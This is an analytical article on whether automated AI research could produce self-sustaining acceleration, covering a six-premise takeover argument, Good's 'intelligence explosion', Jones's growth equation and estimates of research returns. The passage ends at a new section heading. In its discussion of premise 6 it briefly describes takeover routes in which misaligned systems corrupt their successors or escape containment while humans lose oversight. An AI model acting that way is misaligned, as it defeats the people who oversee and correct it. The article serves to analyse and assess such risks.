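# Does automated AI research lead to rapid capability gain? A premise in AI takeover arguments

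## What the premise says and where takeover arguments use it

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI systems. AI companies already hand over part of this work, and writers have long asked what would happen if they handed over all of it. One answer is that each generation of systems would build a better one, and capability would rise very fast. Many takeover arguments use this answer as a premise. A takeover argument holds that AI systems, or a small group of people using them, could gain control that others cannot reverse. This worry goes back at least to 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists a text from that year in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and "at some stage" to take control.

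### How AI progress is made

A company that builds a large AI model starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and uses many computer chips to adjust those numbers until the outputs fit the training data. The result depends on computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms (the methods by which the model learns and runs), and the people who design and run the process. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the human work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, keep the systems working and monitor the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

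AI companies run experiments to test ideas before they commit to a long and costly training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. Ideas that pass these tests lead to better algorithms, and the improvements accumulate. By the paper's estimate, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

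A better algorithm, like a larger supply of chips, lets the company produce a more capable model. Once that model can write code and run experiments, it can help develop its successor. The dispute is about how much this help adds to the successor's capabilities.

### The argument, premise by premise

A takeover argument that rests on this loop needs six premises.

1. AI systems come to do all or nearly all AI research.
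2. Their work speeds up AI progress.
3. The speed-up feeds itself: better systems do better research, which yields still better systems sooner.
4. The resulting gain in capability is large and arrives within a short time.
5. The gain includes abilities that confer power, such as breaking into computer networks, persuading people or planning military operations.
6. People cannot notice the danger and correct course in time.

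If all six premises hold, AI systems or whoever directs them could take control permanently. Premises 2, 3 and 4 together make up the fast-loop premise examined here, the claim that automated AI research leads to a large capability gain in a short time. Each of the three supports the conclusion in a different way.

Premise 2 mostly affects when AI capabilities arrive. If AI help doubles the pace, ten years of progress take five, and a rival with the same tools moves just as fast. The speed-up may still do some harm. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that it would probably favour the processes that create risk over those that reduce it, because safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding would not all keep up.

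If Premise 3 is true, outside limits on AI progress are weaker. Otherwise, the pace depends on how fast companies can hire people and buy chips, and governments can see and restrict both. Faster growth also means that a lead of a few months gives a developer a larger advantage in capability. When capability grows by 10% a month, a developer three months ahead has 1.3 times its rival's capability. At 30% a month, it has 2.2 times. Ord gives this widening gap as a reason to expect a winner-take-all contest.

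If capability increases in small steps over many years, weaker systems misbehave first, and people learn from the damage while it is still limited. Under premise 4, a large jump from one release to the next would remove that opportunity. Premise 4 can be false even if premise 3 is true, because a process can accelerate slowly, or accelerate for a few months and then stall.

The premises on either side of these three need their own support. On premise 5, Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy, and show that the first kind could accelerate without the second. On premise 6, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describes two routes to a takeover. In one, people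 lose oversight of the research, and misaligned systems (those whose aims differ from what their makers intended) corrupt their successors or escape containment. In the other, a state or company uses its lead to override the checks that rivals, courts and other branches of government normally provide. The paper also lists reasons why the checks might hold, including the spread of the technology to competitors and gains in fields where defence has the advantage.

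Premise 1 alone gives the first of these routes part of its force. People who no longer do the research lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in it, however fast it runs. A takeover argument can therefore keep some of its force without the fast loop, though the danger would then develop over a longer period in which people could act.

### What Good's "unquestionably" passes over

The classic statement of the argument, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), is much shorter than the six-premise version. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

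Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. It mentions control only as a proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it in check. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that he "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Premises 5 and 6 come from later authors.

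With the word "unquestionably", Good assumes premises 2, 3 and 4. One objection to premise 2 is that the designer may have to wait for chips, experimental results or a months-long training run before a design becomes a machine. Premise 3 is hidden in a repetition that Good leaves unstated and Ord makes explicit, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Good's reasoning doesn't fix the size of these steps. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 120. For premise 4, Good gives no timetable. If each generation took five years, people would have decades to respond even if capability doubled every generation.

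Cunningham and colleagues cite this sentence of Good's as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for an explosion. In their models, full automation may not produce one, because ideas become harder to find or because some input other than intelligence limits the feedback loop. Other writers had already seen that the argument needs an extra premise. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the vocabulary, quotes two attempts to name it. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2010 of a "proportionality thesis", on which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2013 of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much new thinking power a given amount of thinking power can produce. On both accounts, the explosion that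 Good treated as certain depends on a quantity that would have to be estimated.

One defence of Good is that his machine is far above human level from the start, so human intelligence is behind before any loop begins. The gap matters more for present-day arguments, which start with systems that can do the job of a human AI researcher and depend on the loop to get from there to the machine that Good took as given.

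### Five claims with five different series

Discussions of the premise mix five claims that a numerical example can distinguish. In this example, a measure of capability grows by 10% a month while people do all the research, and the number of staff and chips stays fixed.

| Claim | What it says | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI systems do the research | Their share of the work goes from 20% to 60% to 100%; growth stays at 10% a month |
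| Speed-up | AI help raises the pace | Monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% and stays at 20% |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | The pace keeps rising without more staff or chips | Monthly growth goes 10%, 20%, 30% |
| Intelligence explosion | Years of advance fit into months or less | A year's worth of progress at the old pace takes 12 months, then 4, then 1, then half a month |
| Singular growth | The model's curve reaches infinity at a finite date | Doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on; infinitely many fit into 4 years |

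A company could automate research without speeding it up, by replacing its researchers with an equal quantity of machine labour and saving on salaries. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from "automatability", the point at which AI systems can match human researchers' contributions at equal cost. A company could pass that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

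The condition about staff and chips separates the second claim from the third. AI companies have been adding both quickly, so if a company's progress speeds up while its supply of chips triples, that does not show that its AI systems caused the change. Even a speed-up that grows every year may stop growing when the company stops buying more chips. Self-sustaining acceleration can also be small or brief. If no outside inputs are driving it, monthly growth of 10%, 10.1% and 10.2% qualifies, and so does a spurt of 10%, 20% and 30%, while it lasts, even if growth then falls back to 12%. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely because AI systems will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others.

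An explosion could happen without a loop that keeps strengthening. If full automation raised the pace of progress twentyfold in one jump and the pace then stayed there, five years of progress would fit into three months. Most accounts still rely on the loop, because it is hard to see what would cause such a large jump.

Singular growth is the strongest claim, and takeover arguments depend on it least. The series in the table comes from a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. In the model, AI systems make chips faster, and every doubling of chip speed halves the time until the next. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The infinite value is a sign that the model stops being true at some earlier date. If the doublings instead took 2 years, 1 year and 6 months, and every later doubling took 3 months, capability would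 never reach infinity but would still grow by a factor of 512 within five years.

Every one of these examples depends on the choice of measure, and a claim that AI progress is accelerating means little without a stated measure. Ord illustrates this with chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

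### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Yudkowsky popularised the phrase in the 2000s and may have coined it. It now refers to at least three of the things described in this section. According to a July 2026 note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, people agree only on the core idea that a model's capabilities feed back into the improvement of models. METR includes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term for any such feedback. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

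These meanings can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because a fully autonomous system could improve itself slowly, and growth could become faster than exponential while people still chose the experiments. The first meaning is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. Chips have long run the software that designs better chips, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI has long had feedback loops of its own. They avoid RSI as a technical term and ask whether self-sustaining acceleration occurs. Ord keeps the term and deliberately defines it broadly, including cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon die out. Usage varies even more in the research literature. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found the same vocabulary used for everything from models that revise their own answers to systems that conduct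 AI research.

The term "intelligence explosion" has a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean singular growth, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that years of advances happen in months or less. Ord's main result is that singular growth is hard to achieve, because the time for one turn of the loop would have to shrink towards zero. This is a strong argument against an explosion in the first sense, but it gives little reason to doubt one in the second sense, which is all that premise 4 requires.

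Loose terms matter because they can make evidence for one claim look like evidence for a stronger one. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, under the headline "Intelligence explosion", that Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and described this as "a process known as recursive self-improvement". The same article included Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Putting these claims under a shared label within a few paragraphs suggests that Anthropic's modest observation supports both the forecast of full autonomy and an intelligence explosion.

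Anthropic's own report came out a month later and is more careful in most places. It says of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". Its evidence concerns the work of people who use AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed at a fourfold rise in output. The report concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and that the true rise in output was probably somewhat less than the poll's fourfold figure. Yet it claims that, even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration".

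That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The figures partly support premise 1 and make some speed-up of the kind in premise 2 likely, although lines of code are a poor measure of progress in AI. Premise 3, compounding, would require the extra output to bring the next model forward, and that model to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the research slows it down. One obstacle, which Anthropic itself reports, is that human review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to check. When Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure in their model, the result fell short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, though they expect the effect to be strengthening.

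Later coverage tended to omit these qualifications. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the phrase "erupted on social media" after this report, whose main subject was the productivity of software engineers. Scientific American described recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI systems build their successors "with little human input", where Anthropic had written "fully autonomously". The difference could be large if the remaining human input limits how fast research can go. Evidence for premise 3 has to come from comparing the research labour that each improvement in AI adds with the extra labour that the next improvement requires.

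## Returns to research effort and the threshold for acceleration

Economists already had an equation for that comparison. Many growth models of the early 1990s predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. But in industrialised countries, the number of researchers had multiplied while growth stayed roughly constant. Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) therefore proposed a model in which steady growth requires a research workforce that keeps expanding. Writers on AI have used its central equation to ask what happens when the research itself expands the workforce.

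### Jones's equation

The equation gives the speed at which technology improves:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of technology in Jones's theory and algorithmic efficiency in the AI version. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, whether that compute is used to train a model or to run it. E is effective research labour, the combined work of people and AI systems measured in human-researcher equivalents.

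The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some newcomers duplicate other people's work or get in their way. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

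growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed staff, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years. Ord calls this slowdown the "fishing-out effect" because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Hiring can offset the growing difficulty. To keep growth steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, and the amount of hiring this takes depends on the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. When growth is steady, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research labour. For example, if r is 0.5 and the number of researchers doubles every 20 years, technology doubles every 40 years. If hiring stops, growth fades, however high r is.

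### What full automation changes

In Jones's theory the supply of researchers depends on population growth. Full automation ties it to A instead. Chan and colleagues derive the consequence in the supplement to their paper, starting with improvements that make AI systems cheaper to run. If a system of a given ability needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Research labour is then proportional to running efficiency:

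E = kA

The constant k depends on how much compute the company gives to this work. With kA in place of E, the growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now doubles the research labour, which multiplies A's growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up easy ideas, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β (r above 1), the growth rate rises with every doubling, even though the company adds no staff or chips. This self-sustaining acceleration is premise 3 of the takeover argument. If λ equals β, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

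*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same point with a toy model that avoids exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double running efficiency, so that two researchers then fit on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it is done in 1.5 months, and if the number of papers needed keeps rising by 50% each time, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling of efficiency requires less than twice as much work as the last.

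Ideas can therefore get harder to find without stopping the acceleration. Agriculture and drug development have needed ever more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress, and sceptics of a fast feedback loop often cite such findings. However, better seeds do not increase the number of plant breeders, whereas under full automation better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers. Acceleration then depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

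### How fast the pace would rise

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the formula. They average the central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so an r of about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the first doubling they use the recent pace of software progress, at which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. The following ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. The pace has risen tenfold after 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the lengths:

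4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then A is 512 times its starting value, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

This result depends on λ being above 1. Taken literally, λ = 1.40 means that doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2.6, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect, in which added researchers duplicate each other's work. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in Jones's equation. If λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, r falls just below 1 and the acceleration disappears.

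The ratio r can be estimated more reliably than either exponent alone. Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. λ and β can't be estimated separately from steady growth, but they affect the forecast because the speed of acceleration depends on λ − β, while r determines only whether progress accelerates. With r held at 1.39, the tenfold rise in pace takes 23 months if λ is 1 and β is 0.72, but 44 months if λ is 0.5.

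The equation also becomes less trustworthy towards the end of the 17 months. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so even an endless series of them would take only about 19 months. In the model, efficiency therefore becomes infinite just two months after the pace has risen tenfold. The model has to fail before then, and it might fail before the pace has risen tenfold.

Ord uses r for the exponent in the equation after automation, 1 + λ − β, whereas here it always means λ/β, the returns to research effort. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β. In Chan and colleagues' example, both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the returns to research effort are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

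### A jump at the start

Chan and colleagues start their calculation from today's pace, as if AI systems took over the research with the same output as the present staff. Automation might instead bring a sudden increase in research labour. If E becomes m times larger while A is unchanged, the pace rises by a factor of m^λ. This jump changes k but not λ − β, so it cannot turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one. It does shorten every doubling by the same factor, which can matter more than the value of r.

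If λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, values chosen only for illustration, then r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Assuming a doubling at today's pace takes 4.5 months, nine doublings starting from that pace take 107 months. If automation first makes research ten times as fast, they take 11 months. The table compares these cases with Chan and colleagues' example and two further illustrations, all under the same assumption about today's pace.

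| λ and β | r | Pace at the start | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 (Chan and colleagues) | 1.39 | today's | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 1.00 and 0.95 | 1.05 | today's | 0.97 | 35 months |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 | today's | 1.00 | 40 months |
| 0.70 and 1.00 | 0.70 | today's | 1.23 | 107 months |
| 0.70 and 1.00 | 0.70 | ten times today's | 1.23 | 11 months |

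In the last row, AI progress slows from the first day but still achieves in 11 months what would take more than three years at today's pace. The pace would stay above today's level for about 17 months after automation. This would be an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, even without self-sustaining acceleration.

Conversely, premise 3 is true in the row with r at 1.05, yet nine doublings take almost three years, only five months less than at a constant pace. The pace would take about ten years to rise tenfold. By then A would have doubled 66 times, and nobody knows whether algorithms can improve anywhere near that much. Knowing whether r is above or below 1 is therefore not enough to establish or refute premise 4.

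At λ = 0.7, a tenfold rise in pace takes 27 times as much research labour. Chan and colleagues think that much larger increases in labour are possible. They start with the tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day, on the order of ten trillion, and divide by the 500,000 that models produced on average in runs of up to eight hours on research tasks. The result is the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. They assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

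Forethought also expects the equivalent of millions of top researchers but guesses at a much smaller effect on the pace of progress. The report estimates that AI efficiency doubles about every six months and suggests that full automation might shorten this to a month or two, making progress three to six times faster. It also allows that the first systems able to do all the research may be very expensive to run. If they have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Some of the speed-up should also come before full automation, while AI systems do most of the research, leaving a smaller jump for the final step.

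Even so, Forethought finds that a fizzle could bring large gains. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total gain of about 30 times in a little under a year. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the table. The value of r is the same, but Forethought leaves out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to 1.43.

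### The same threshold from elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues derive the threshold differently, using elasticities, and their method also covers partial automation. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues trace every path by which a higher A affects dA/dt, the speed of improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path, and add the results. The sum is the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. If it is above 1, a 1% rise in A raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%, so the percentage growth rate also rises and progress accelerates without outside help.

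In their baseline model, a higher A affects the speed of improvement in two ways. It makes the next discoveries easier or harder to find, and it makes AI systems better at research. In Jones's equation, the first effect has an elasticity of 1 − β. Through the second effect, under full automation, a 1% rise in A adds 1% to research labour, which raises the speed of improvement by λ%. The total elasticity is 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

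This version is more useful when research labour grows more slowly than A. Suppose a 1% rise in A raises effective research labour by only h per cent. The total elasticity is then 1 − β + λh, and the condition for acceleration becomes r × h > 1. For example, if people and AI systems each supply half of the effective labour, and their contributions simply add together, h is 0.5 and r must exceed 2. Acceleration could therefore begin before full automation if returns were high enough, and the required value of r would fall as the AI share grew. Cunningham and colleagues split h into two factors that researchers could try to measure: how much a gain in efficiency raises AI capabilities, and how much a gain in capabilities raises research effort.

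Their condition describes one moment only. The elasticities can fall as A rises, which is how a spurt of acceleration ends.

### What the derivation takes for granted

Jones's equation is itself an assumption. Forethought defends it by arguing that researchers find easy ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by a percentage. It also cites transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. But that is evidence about production, where much of the gain may come from practice in manufacturing. Forethought lists the choice of equation among the possible mistakes that could overturn its analysis. Ord shows that if dA/dt equals A × log A instead, growth is still faster than exponential, but A never reaches infinity at a finite date.

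The step from E to kA is best justified when A means running efficiency. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and more efficient training gives a company better systems rather than more copies of the old ones. Chan and colleagues still assume that effective labour rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could be wrong in either direction. If a crowd of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, an improvement in ability may add more labour than the assumption implies, in which case h is above 1 and the threshold for r is lower. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could work on raising their intelligence as well as their efficiency. He adds that the model describes a "labour explosion", since intelligence does not appear in its equations.

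Writing E as kA also assumes that people do none of the research and that each improvement takes effect immediately, without a training run. The equation also omits experimental compute, the chips on which researchers test their ideas. Chan and colleagues deliberately count labour as the only growing input, to find out what software progress could do with a roughly fixed stock of chips. They point out that r is lower under this definition than if labour, data and compute all grew together. A value of r estimated from years in which companies were buying chips rapidly may therefore be too high for a loop that runs without new ones.

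The worked examples keep λ and β constant, which cannot last because algorithms on a fixed set of chips must eventually reach a physical limit, where r would be zero. Forethought argues that early automation makes acceleration more likely, since less of the available improvement will have been used up when the loop begins, but nobody knows how much is available. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas Chan and colleagues' example starts with efficiency growing more than sixfold a year and requires r to stay at 1.39 through a 512-fold gain.

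## Estimates of the returns in AI research

The r of 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example comes from historical data on AI research. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a field's output by the growth rate of its research workforce. This can mislead when growth has been uneven, so a more careful method is to fit Jones's equation to data from each year. With either method, the result depends heavily on what counts as output and who counts as a researcher.

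### Why falling productivity does not settle the question

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, made measurements of this kind well known. They compared research effort with results in several industries and found that the growth produced by each researcher had fallen sharply. In computer chips, doubling transistor density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

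That decline shows that ideas are getting harder to find (β is above zero), but it leaves open whether r is above 1, because growth per researcher falls whenever a field hires more people and keeps growing at the same rate. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration under full automation. Forethought cites similar estimates for computing hardware, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. It warns that both may be too high, because manufacturing experience and economies of scale also made chips cheaper.

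The same method gives an r of only about 0.27 for the American economy as a whole. From 1948 to 2014, research input grew by 5.15% a year, while total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year. Bloom and colleagues got 0.32 with a slightly different calculation. Research productivity fell here as it did in the previous case, although r was well above 1 in that case.

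Even the low estimate for the economy is less certain than it looks. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's equation to Bloom and colleagues' data and could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data gave about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations. The estimate of r holds if research effort drove productivity, which has to be assumed. Erdil and colleagues say that this problem is common, and that in many fields no available measure of research input significantly improves the equation's fit to the data.

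### The first estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI also applied their methods to five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Each improvement let the program reach the same playing strength with less computation, so the updates provided a detailed record of its efficiency.

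For the other four fields, they had few data points and used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values for each parameter and narrows it with the available data. When data are scarce, the starting range still affects the estimates. In computer vision, they measured research input by counting the people who wrote papers that dealt with both computer vision and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

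| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer vision, measured by training compute | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Chess | 0.8 |

Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, because the logic and optimisation programs don't normally use neural networks and the figure for reinforcement learning concerns data instead of compute. The 90% range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also discounts chess because the algorithms studied don't depend on deep learning, which is not entirely right, since Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Chess is the only one of the five areas with a central estimate below 1, and it has the best record of output.

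Later work has used these results as though they gave a single number for software. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a default r of 1.25, citing Erdil and colleagues' results for fields such as computer vision and chess. Its default β is 0.32, uncertain by about a factor of ten. With λ fixed at the model's 0.4, a tenfold range centred on 0.32 would allow any r between about 0.4 and 4.

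### Adjusting the estimates by judgement

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson write in Forethought's report that these figures miss much of the progress in AI software. The computer vision estimate covers only the efficiency of training. Developers also improve a model after its main training run, by fine-tuning it on selected examples or adding software that lets it use tools. Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements were equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute every year, compared with 2.8-fold for better training algorithms. The two gains multiply, so counting both would roughly double the growth rate of output, and therefore r.

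Eth and Davidson suggest that r could double again because new systems can do things that older ones could not do, however much was spent on them. They estimate that r is between about 1 and 4. As a rough check, they divide the median annual improvement in algorithms of all kinds (28% on large problems) by the annual growth of the American programming workforce and of computer science degrees (about 7%). The result is 4, though they advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt".

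They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. In the past, growing compute let researchers run more and larger experiments and look for algorithms that work only at previously untried scales, so each new scale may have made new discoveries easy to find. In a forum comment, Davidson gave a median estimate of about 3 for rising compute and argued for a further reduction if the scale of hardware stayed fixed.

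The upward adjustments are less well supported than the estimates they modify. The first rests on an informal figure, and Eth and Davidson offer no measurement for the second. Both also assume that the original count of researchers still applies after the extra output is added. People produce the gains from fine-tuning and tools too, and if their numbers grew faster than the number of researchers originally counted, doubling r is too large an adjustment. On a ratio scale, the final range of 0.5 to 2 is centred on the threshold of 1.

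### Estimates for language models

Erdil and colleagues did not cover language models, the AI systems most likely to automate research. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They used existing estimates of software progress as the output and the number of research papers as the input. For language models, they counted papers that the OpenAlex database classed under both natural language processing and deep learning.

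Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% chance of containing r according to their method, is 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, both include values below 1. All three intervals overlap so much that they give little reason to think returns differ between the subfields.

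Taken at face value, these results make an r above 1 more likely than not. But the intervals don't include uncertainty about whether Jones's equation is correct or whether the papers track research effort. If either assumption is wrong, the true value could lie outside all three intervals. Chan and colleagues still relied on these estimates in September 2026, and listed several reasons the true value might be higher or lower.

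### Who counts as a researcher

The calculation uses only growth rates, so leaving out some researchers doesn't change the estimate if their numbers have grown as fast as those of the researchers counted. A narrow count can distort the estimate because young specialities usually grow faster than the wider field. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who studies game-playing software. The narrow count would probably show faster growth in input, and therefore a lower r.

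A count of language papers leaves out work that contributed a lot to language models. For example, the transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses shortcuts between layers that Ho and Whitfill trace to computer vision. But adding all computer vision papers would include many that have nothing to do with language models. Ho and Whitfill also suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research inside AI companies. If so, an estimate of the returns based only on the companies' own inputs is too low, unless academic ideas contribute little because they often fail in very large models.

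Paper counts also miss much of the work inside companies, where many people train models and never publish. If the number of these people has grown faster than the number of papers, research input has risen by more than the paper count shows, and r is lower than estimated. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) instead counts people employed in occupations relevant to AI research. This count should include staff who don't publish, but it may also include people who mostly apply existing methods.

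Counting papers instead of authors could also change the result if the average researcher has become more or less prolific. Ho and Whitfill chose papers to allow for differences in productivity, although Chan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of unique authors. Neither count measures changes in the average researcher's ability. If the field's growth has attracted less able people, effective labour has grown more slowly than the number of authors, and r is higher than estimated.

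### What counts as output

Researchers have to measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly. One method is to pick a test and a pass mark, then track how much compute successive systems need to reach that mark. Another is to fit a statistical model to data from many systems and infer an average rate of progress. The first method can give very different results for different tests. OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every four months in the board game Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. The Go and Dota figures came from rougher analyses over shorter periods.

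For language models, Epoch AI used the second method and estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval, five to 14 months). With the same growth in research input, a five-month doubling time gives an r almost three times as high as a 14-month one. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for language models and assumed that progress had been steady. They note that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have sped up progress, and that a steady rate would hide this.

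Chan and colleagues agree with Eth and Davidson that the estimates of r may be too low because they leave out most gains made after the main training run.

Most of these estimates use training efficiency as a proxy for running efficiency, which determines how many automated researchers can run. In image recognition, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16, so either measure would give about the same r. For language models, the cost of running a system of fixed ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, according to an informal analysis that Forethought cites. This is much faster than the eight-month doubling in training efficiency, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of the fall in cost. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures.

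Measuring output as intelligence instead of efficiency might give a lower r, because intelligence, according to Ho and Whitfill, has plausibly grown much more slowly. They found little data on how much research labour a gain in intelligence adds.

### Credit for growing compute

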